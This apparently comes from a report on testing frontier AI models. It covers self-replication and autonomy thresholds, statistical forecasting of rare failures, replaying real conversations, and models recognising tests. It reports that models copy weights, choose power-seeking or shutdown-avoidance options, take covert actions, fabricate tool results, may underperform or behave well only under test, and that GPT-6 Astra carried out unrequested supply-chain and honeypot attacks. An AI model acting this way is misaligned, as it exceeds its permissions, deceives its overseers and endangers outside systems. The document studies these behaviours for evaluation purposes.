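Testers can't safely release a model onto the internet to see whether it spreads, so they test the necessary skills separately. AISI's RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks published in 2025, divides self-replication into four parts. A model has to obtain money and computing power, get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), install a working copy on another computer, and keep that copy running. The first models AISI tested could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last.

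This division suits an inability argument because a model has to manage every part, so one weak skill is enough to stop it if no person helps and the model can't work around the weakness.

Between 2023 and 2025, the success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60%. As an illustration, if those rates applied to each of the four parts and the parts were independent, a model with a 5% rate would complete all four about six times in a million attempts. At 60%, it would do so 13% of the time, and ten attempts would give it about a 75% chance of at least one success.

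In practice the parts are not independent, and AISI runs its tests in simplified settings. An escaped model would also have to keep running while its developer and the owners of the computers looked for it. The newer scores therefore don't show that a model could replicate in the wild, but they are much too high for a developer to use them to rule this out.

### When does AI research count as automated?

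Some companies also set a capability threshold for AI research. Anthropic's policy has two tests: whether a model could replace the company's research scientists and engineers, and whether AI has dramatically sped up the company's progress. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the second as the point where the company makes two years of progress in one. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next one faster. Rodriguez worries that every round leaves people less time to check a new model before it starts work on its successor.

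Developers also relied on test tasks at first to assess autonomy, but models became too capable for those tasks to be informative. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum post about Claude Opus 4.6, gives an example from that model's system card. With one experimental set of tools, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up on a task where Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. According to the post, Anthropic then based its judgement about autonomy mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions.

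Another approach is to record how agents do on researchers' real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Their success rate was 79% on monitoring training runs but only 25% on writing code to run and serve models.

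These figures are far below what METR's time horizons would suggest. A model with a horizon of a working week should complete well over half of all four-hour tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messier. That is a good reason not to treat a week-long horizon as the ability to do a week of independent research. But OpenAI's success rates, though they depend on which tasks its staff hand over, at least doubled in seven months and are too high to show that models cannot do tasks of this length.

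The most ambitious approach is to measure the pace of research across the whole company. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and did not cross the threshold for acceleration. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic relied on finding no sustained doubling of research speed. The margin was small by then, as the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

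Meanwhile, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the public results. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was that the pace of progress had doubled, although it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

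Rodriguez reports an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks the benchmark scores may show a speed-up of only 1.4 times. One of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that Anthropic had redacted METR's main evidence and left only the scores.

Outsiders can't settle that dispute, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were removed because they were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

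Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to Rodriguez. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this early warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's later filing for its stock market listing says it has now crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

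A company can cross this threshold before its models can do research alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people, with only early signs of larger contributions by AI alone. It is also hard to tell whether a company has crossed the threshold, because METR's interval for the benchmark trend runs from well below two to well above it. Staff surveys don't help much. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, while the company's measured progress had only doubled.

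Timing is also a problem, because a company can find out how much a model has sped up its research only after its staff have used the model for a while. By then, the model has already had the access that the inability argument was supposed to justify.

### What a ceiling on autonomy covers

An AI system with limited autonomy can't escape human control, but it may still be able to cause a serious accident. A single command can delete a company's live database, and a single overloaded line causes the blackout in Shah and colleagues' power grid example. A less capable agent might be more likely to make such a mistake. People could also gradually hand over decisions to many simple systems, none of which could run a long project or copy itself.

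A rising autonomy score is a warning about misuse as well as accidents. The agents that crossed AISI's simulated networks carried out whole attacks on their own, and a criminal with little skill could use the same ability. A developer might respond to only one of these dangers. Blocking malicious customers and guarding the model against theft does little about an agent that the developer's own staff are running. Rodriguez describes two kinds of precaution that Anthropic planned for its research threshold. One was making its models harder to steal. The other, which deals with accidents, was monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

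This overlap isn't a problem when a model scores low, because failing the one test is evidence against both dangers, as in Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb. If the model passes, its score doesn't show which danger is greater.

A test can also understate a model's ability, because the testers stop too soon or the model does badly on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR decide that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist designed to show whether the measurements were misleading. Both checks were sensible, but the first depends on the model's written reasoning being a fair guide to its behaviour, and the second depends on the company answering fully. Tests of released models also miss any models a developer is using only internally, and Anthropic had three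 internal models that were better than any the public had seen.

The earlier results were still useful. While models were clearly too weak to replicate themselves or automate research, testers could use low scores to rule out the most extreme accidents before release, without solving the much harder problem of predicting behaviour. It would be a mistake to keep citing those low scores after scores had risen, or to treat them as evidence about accidents that can happen without a model escaping.

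In June 2026, METR still thought that limited capability did more than alignment to keep the risk of a catastrophic loss of control low, but it expected alignment to matter more as models improved. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR said it might become more worried if later models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It did not think testers could distinguish better behaviour from better concealment in an ordinary pre-release evaluation, since they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

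## Rare failures and how their frequency is forecast

When a developer can no longer argue that a model is too weak to cause a serious accident, it needs to know how often the model would cause one. It can run the model many times and count the failures, but if failures are rare, the count will usually be zero. The developer then has to work out how strongly that result supports a low failure rate.

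### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that one use has no effect on the next. The chance of a clean run is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who see *n* clean runs can rule out any value of *p* that would make such a result surprising. By convention, "surprising" means that it would happen less than 5% of the time, so the highest value they cannot rule out is given by:

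*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

If a model completes 10,000 test runs without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most three in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

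The rule also assumes that the test runs resemble real use and that testers recognise every failure. If testers would notice only half the failures, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ *n*.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by a different route. They asked what someone with no earlier opinion of a program should expect after seeing it work without failure for a time *t₀*. The chance that it will keep working for a further time *t* is:

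*chance = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)*

A program that has run for some number of hours without failing has an even chance of running that long again without a failure. If we count runs instead of hours, a model with 10,000 failure-free runs would have about one chance in 100,000 of getting through a billion uses without a failure.

Someone who already had good reason to trust the program could be more confident, but mostly because of those earlier reasons. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a buyer who wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand hours. To reach that level of confidence after the test, the buyer would need to have been almost as confident before it.

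### The limits of testing in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. By the early 1990s, a common target for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test software that must almost never fail. Its example is a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. One failure is too few for a good estimate,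 and waiting for three would take 342 years.

Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut in which programmers fix each bug as they find it, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In one experiment, after the first six bugs were removed, a program went from failing on nearly every input to failing on fewer than one in a thousand. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required standard after 23 bugs were removed, but the last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. More generally, they warned that a formula that fits failure rates high enough to measure may not fit rates too low to measure, and that no experiment of practical length could show whether it does.

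Testing also brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can introduce a new fault, and the only way to be sure it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again. AI developers have a similar problem whenever they train a model further to remove a bad behaviour. The training may change the model's other behaviour, so runs without failures from before the change are weaker evidence about the model that customers will use.

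Littlewood and Strigini thought that tests could justify somewhat stronger claims when combined with other evidence, such as a company's long record of reliable products or a mathematical proof that part of a design is correct. They thought that even this combined evidence would fall far short of justifying a claim of only one failure in a billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what anyone can show about software depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. They rejected some later readers' view that the earlier work had set a fixed limit. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and the main doubts had shifted to whether the simulation was faithful and whether the software that marked the results could be trusted.

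Language models are well suited to long simulated tests because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Testers can also measure how close a model came to failing, which is another advantage over aircraft software.

### Measuring near misses

A language model chooses each token of its answer partly at random, so the same query (a message sent to the model) can get different answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour testers are looking for. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts on average, that query's elicitation probability is one in 10,000. A tester who sent it once would almost certainly see a refusal.

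Testers can estimate this probability by sending the query many times and counting the bad answers. For one exact answer, they can instead calculate the probability by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive token. This takes only one pass through the model and works even when the probability is far too small to estimate by counting.

Most of the danger usually comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities. *Q(n)* is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. *Q(100)* is therefore the threshold for the riskiest 1% of queries, and in a deployment with 100,000 queries, the riskiest one should have a probability near *Q(100,000)*. Testers with only 1,000 queries can't measure *Q(100,000)*, so they have to extrapolate.

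Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

*score = −ln(−ln p)*

The score rises as *p* rises. They then borrow a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three standard patterns. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, and if the scores follow it, their upper tail has a simple shape:

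*ln(share of queries above a given score) ≈ a × score + b*

Here *a* is a negative number, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Since a share of 1/*n* of the queries lies above the score that corresponds to *Q(n)*, we can rearrange the formula to get:

*score at Q(n) ≈ −(ln n + b) ÷ a*

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore adds the same amount to the score. Jones and colleagues find *a* and *b* by fitting a straight line through the ten highest scores in the test.

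In this invented example, testers have measured the first two levels and want to forecast the others:

| Number of queries | Score | Elicitation probability at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | about 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | about 1.7% |

The score rises by 0.41 at each step. If the testers had sent each of their 1,000 queries once, they would very probably have seen no failure. Yet they can forecast that among 100,000 queries, one will produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts. A person who found that query and sent it 100 times would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

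The forecast is sensitive to what happens to be in the test sample. If the second measurement had been one in 20,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to 0.6%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's models, starting with misuse. They chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had a model write 100,000 queries on each, all meant to draw out a particular piece of harmful information. They then used small samples of these queries to forecast how likely the most effective query in a much larger sample would be to produce the harmful output. In most of these tests, that output was one specific sentence.

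Misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the highest value among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. That share fell to 72% across a wider range of settings, which covered four models, test samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it gives a developer false confidence.

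A simpler method, tested for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50) for the Gumbel method and 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the bell curve.

The forecasts were off by 50-fold on average, although 72% were within tenfold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even a huge relative error made little practical difference. But a developer who relies on one forecast can't tell whether it is one of the very inaccurate ones.

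The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller, more realistic experiment. Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that any useful instructions would contain. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In some cases, no test query succeeded more than half the time, but at least one query in the larger sample did. The method predicted this outcome in 75% of those cases. However, these forecasts were shorter, covering at most 10,000 queries.

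### Power-seeking without an attacker

The same method also applies to accidents, because a query doesn't have to come from someone who wants the bad result. Businesses often adapt a model with a system prompt, which gives it standing instructions such as "you are a legal assistant", and some harmless-looking instructions might make the model behave worse. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for different fields and personalities, and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself or important information elsewhere. Here, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would choose the bad option.

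When forecasting the model's highest chance of choosing the bad option across thousands of prompts, the Gumbel method was off by an average of 5 percentage points and the bell curve by 12. The errors were 14 and 18 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test sample had made the model favour the bad option. When forecasting how often a system prompt would tip the model towards the bad option, the Gumbel method was typically off by a factor of about 11, and the bell curve by a factor of more than 10,000.

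However, forecasting a model's answers is easier than forecasting its actions. One question gave the model a choice between analysing data for a government agency's existing policies and creating new ones, and choosing new policies counted as seeking power. A model that picks that answer may never try to take control of anything. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does when it can respond freely. They did show that the statistical method works for at least some behaviour that no attacker is trying to produce.

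Jones and colleagues think that developers could apply the method to billions of queries by extending the line only slightly further. Butler and Finelli warned about this kind of step. The experiments for these forecasts stopped at 90,000 queries, and the trend may change beyond that point. The warning has less force here than it did for aircraft, because a developer can keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release and check whether they are rising as forecast. Jones and colleagues suggest using the method for this kind of monitoring.

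A more serious weakness is that some failures may have no near misses. Suppose an insider has secretly trained a model to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase. The elicitation probability could be near zero for every query without the phrase, and a line through the ten highest scores would then not reveal the phrase's effect.

### Replaying real conversations

Jones and colleagues worked with queries that a model had written. To forecast accidents in ordinary use, a developer would rather have the requests that people really send. OpenAI has these from its earlier models, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how the company uses them. The method has five steps:

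1. Staff take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Staff add any new kinds to their list, fix the instructions for an AI grader, and use it to estimate how often each kind occurs.
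5. If the company releases the model, staff run the same grader on real conversations with it and compare the results with the forecast.

If 20 out of 100,000 new replies contain a certain kind of lie, for example, the forecast is simply 20 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 used GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each used GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All the users had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and the company removed identifying information before the analysis. The sample excluded business accounts, programmers' direct access to the models, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to ordinary ChatGPT use.

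The grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These included disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and misaligned actions, such as making up a tool's result or falsely reporting that a task was finished.

### What the simulation got right and wrong

A developer may first want to know whether a problem will become more or less common. OpenAI usually tested this by running the new model on a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which it calls Challenging Prompts. Over three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

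In three of the older method's six misses, neither the old model nor the new one had produced any extremist content on the Challenging Prompts, so the method predicted no change, but the real rate did change. When smaller changes are included, the gap between the methods narrows to 20 correct predictions against 16, out of 27.

This comparison provides little evidence about accidents, because OpenAI had Challenging Prompts only for disallowed content. Across all the categories, including misaligned actions, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 84% of the cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

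For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues used a stricter test, registering three hypotheses in advance. The first was that the simulation would forecast rates better than assuming no change from the previous model, and the results did not support it. The simulation was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would count as support).

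The second hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast rates better than Challenging Prompts. It did so in six of nine categories, and the average difference just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). But the researchers had corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the real results, so they do not treat the hypothesis as confirmed.

The figures above come from forecasts that the team registered on 20 April 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The team had registered its first forecasts on 6 March, before the release, and then improved the simulation. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, did not significantly beat either alternative (p = 0.64 and 0.13).

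The simulation beat the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This is encouraging because developers mainly want to know about changes, but they can't know before release which categories will change that much.

The accuracy of the forecasts varied widely between categories. The grader found lies about tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2. The simulation forecast that this rate would rise to 198 with GPT-5.4, and it rose to 207. The forecast was much less accurate for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The rate was 11 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2. The simulation forecast a fall to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

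To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Because the model and conversations matched real use, any remaining difference had to come from the conditions in which the simulation ran. Those conditions explained most of the largest errors, and without their effect the biggest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this. Littlewood and Strigini described this problem in 2011, when they wrote that cheap simulated tests would leave people with doubts about the simulation.

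Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence for the audit in step three. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later ran the audit on a simulation of that model, they found the audit would have caught the behaviour before release. But the behaviour was fairly common, and one success is little evidence of how well the audit finds rare ones.

The third registered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about one in 35,000 replies. The audit of real conversations found none. The rule of three would give a tighter limit of one in 233,000 for 700,000 conversations with no such behaviour. Williams and colleagues set a looser limit because they assumed that the audit would reliably find a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for as many as ten unknown kinds. An unnoticed misbehaviour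 just below their limit could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

### Whether the model can tell

A model should be less likely to realise that it is being tested when the test uses real conversations, because they contain few signs of a test. To check this, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 a mixture of its own test transcripts and real conversations and asked it which were tests. It recognised at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also judged 5.4% of the real conversations to be tests, many of them from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

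The researchers also looked at GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model wrote that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in conventional alignment tests, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of cases in real use. A third measure was how often the model reasoned about how its work would be checked or scored, which it did in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the figures for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

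### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's work is harder to replay. An agent may read files, run programs and send requests to other computers hundreds of times in one task, and the results depend on the state of those computers at the time. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the accidents that the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The second model could look up what the tools had returned in the original task and run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time. It could also search a database of past tool responses and had read-only access to network services.

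A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real ending with a simulated ending for the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra sources of information and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, the rates of misbehaviour were also similar to those in the real tasks.

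These results are promising, but GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, and a different judge might detect things it missed. The results also do not show that the method can forecast how a new agent will behave. Williams and colleagues made forecasts for GPT-5.5 but did not report how the forecasts compared with its later behaviour.

This kind of test matters most for accidents inside the company before release, but only the developer has the records to run it. For ordinary chat, outsiders can run a similar test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time. An outside auditor could use them as a rough check on a company's own figures.

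### Failures that neither method reaches

Both methods depend on future use resembling the sample, which it doesn't when a developer gives a model new tools. If a chat model gains the ability to make payments, earlier conversations will contain no payments, so they can't show how often it will make payment errors. Staff could invent conversations that include payments, but they would again have to guess what people will ask for and how the surrounding systems will respond.

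New users cause a similar problem. A more capable model may attract people with different and riskier work, and attackers change their requests once they see what the model refuses. Even without a new model, rates of model misbehaviour at OpenAI often changed more from week to week than from one release to the next. Williams and colleagues now think sampling only the most recent conversations may be better, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

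The model's own behaviour can also change, since a developer may update it after release, or it may act differently late in a long task than in a single reply. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns of a chat, but an agent that works for days has more opportunity to drift. Some forecasts of deception would also become too low if later models stopped revealing what they are trying to do in their written reasoning, because the grader relies on that reasoning.

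Other failures are too rare for the sample. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. A developer could also measure elicitation probabilities on real conversations and extrapolate from those, which would combine the realistic requests of simulation with extrapolation's ability to estimate rarer failures. Both approaches still need the old conversations to contain some sign of the danger.

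Frequency is also the wrong thing to measure if a single event would be unacceptable. OpenAI could learn from its mistake about calculator hacking because the behaviour did little harm and happened often enough to count. Nobody could check a forecast about loss of control in the same way, because people might be unable to make corrections after the first case. Littlewood and Strigini thought the solution for critical software was to design the surrounding system to rely on it less. They cited British nuclear industry guidelines under which designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

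## Testing what a model tends to do when it may recognise the test

Some dangerous situations are so rare in ordinary use that a developer can't learn how a model handles them by counting incidents. For example, an agent may work for months without getting a task it could finish only by breaking into another company's server. In a propensity evaluation, testers create such a situation and see what the model does. This works only if the model behaves as it would in real use, so evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the result misleading.

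### How testers look for bad tendencies

The most direct method is a staged scenario. Testers give an agent simulated tools and a task that conflicts with its instructions, and count how often it breaks the rules to finish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a scenario based on ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking challenges. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted a second copy of the answer as bait, called a honeypot, in a service that the agent had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

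In an automated audit, one model simulates the user and the tools and tries many approaches on the model under test, while another reads the transcripts and scores them. Anthropic has released two programs for this. Petri starts from short descriptions of situations and looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. Bloom generates scenarios to estimate how often a single behaviour chosen by researchers occurs.

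Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview covered about 1,150 scenarios in 2,300 sessions, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of that model's system card. At two sessions per scenario, an audit can find many kinds of bad behaviour but can't measure how often a rare one happens. The auditor and the judge are also language models, and they may overlook the same things.

Testers can also review transcripts of what a model did in training and in the company's own use. OpenAI now has a monitor check all work in which Astra uses tools and grade misbehaviour by severity. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a wider misaligned plan, and OpenAI says it has seen none from Astra. Transcripts of real work don't contain the clues that can reveal a staged test,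 but they only show what the model did with the opportunities it happened to get.

Finally, researchers can inspect a model's internal activity, the numbers its network computes as it works. They look for patterns that correspond to a concept, such as "this content is fake", and check when those patterns become active. This method doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually lack.

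### Training a model not to hide things

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a joint study of scheming. They staged scenarios and counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports covert actions in leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

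The researchers then trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before they acted. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, but a few serious failures remained.

The study also tracked how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it was in a test. In one training run, this rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI warned that growing awareness of being tested might explain some of the apparent improvement in behaviour.

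If a model wrote that it was being tested in a fifth of the tests, took no covert actions in those, and otherwise behaved as before, its rate of covert actions would fall by roughly a fifth, from 13% to a little over 10%. Awareness that models put into words therefore can't explain most of a thirtyfold drop, unless it was much more common in the retrained models, though unstated awareness could.

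### What a clean result can show

A model that behaves well in a test may be safe, or it may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. A model can do the latter without intending to deceive anyone. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test simply made its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 focus more on its ethical principles, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*.

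To see how quickly awareness weakens the evidence, suppose that a model misbehaves with probability *m* when it thinks the situation is real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share *a* of tests. Then:

*chance of n clean runs = (1 − m × (1 − a))^n*

A perfectly safe model would always give *n* clean runs. For the result to be 20 times as likely from a safe model as from this one, the chance above has to fall to 5%. By the same approximation as in the rule of three, that takes:

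*n ≈ 3 ÷ (m × (1 − a))*

If the model misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks the situation is real, testers need this many clean runs:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| None | about 30 |
| 50% | about 60 |
| 90% | about 300 |
| 99% | about 3,000 |
| All | no number is enough |

The formula assumes that recognition happens independently at random in each run. In practice it probably depends on the scenario, and a model that recognises a scenario as a test once will usually do so again. Thousands of runs of the same test may therefore add little to the first 30, and testers would learn more from new scenarios.

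Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI points out that a model might act carelessly because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment. Bad behaviour in a test still shows that the model is capable of it and that its training hasn't ruled it out, but it doesn't show how often the model would behave that way in real use.

### Attacks inside a simulation

This ambiguity affects AISI's pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra. AISI based the scenario on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. The agent faced a difficult hacking challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated all the responses from the agent's tools, using a version of Petri, and the agent could not reach any real system.

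AISI counted how often the agent completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on simulated software outside the scope of the challenge. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* adds that AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity, so the figures don't describe the product customers use.

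OpenAI had reported a lower rate for Astra earlier that month, 12% (60 attacks in 499 runs). The reason for the difference is unclear. In that earlier set of tests, AISI also tried ruling out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, and attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs. The true rate under the clearer instructions could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 2,000 to one in 70. That is a big improvement, but even at the lowest rate in that range, a developer running a million similar tasks would have to expect about 500 attacks.

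Astra usually considered what it was allowed to do. In a subset of runs especially likely to lead to an attack, it always considered the scope of the challenge in its written reasoning. It tried to ask for permission in 81% of cases, while the two older models never asked. In 27% of cases, Astra went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Help Net Security reports that these messages told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took that as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated.

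Astra also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that its surroundings were simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world. But AISI knew of earlier security incidents in which models from other companies had wrongly said that parts of their environment were simulated, and had then acted against real targets. A model's belief that it is in a simulation is therefore a weak safeguard. AISI started follow-up experiments to find out how much this belief influenced Astra, and concluded that the model might attempt the same behaviour in the real world.

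The result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's honeypot test. Both tests combined a very difficult hacking problem with a forbidden shortcut, but Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test and worse in AISI's. Skill may explain part of the difference. AISI's figures are for completed attacks, and Astra is a much better hacker, so it may have finished attacks that the older model would have abandoned. The shortcuts also differed, as OpenAI put its shortcut in the test's own infrastructure, while the targets in AISI's simulation belonged to outsiders.

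OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on honeypots designed to resemble this test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. Astra may have learned to avoid some kinds of forbidden shortcut without learning a general rule against them all. OpenAI says a test with two planted services gives only limited evidence about other tasks.

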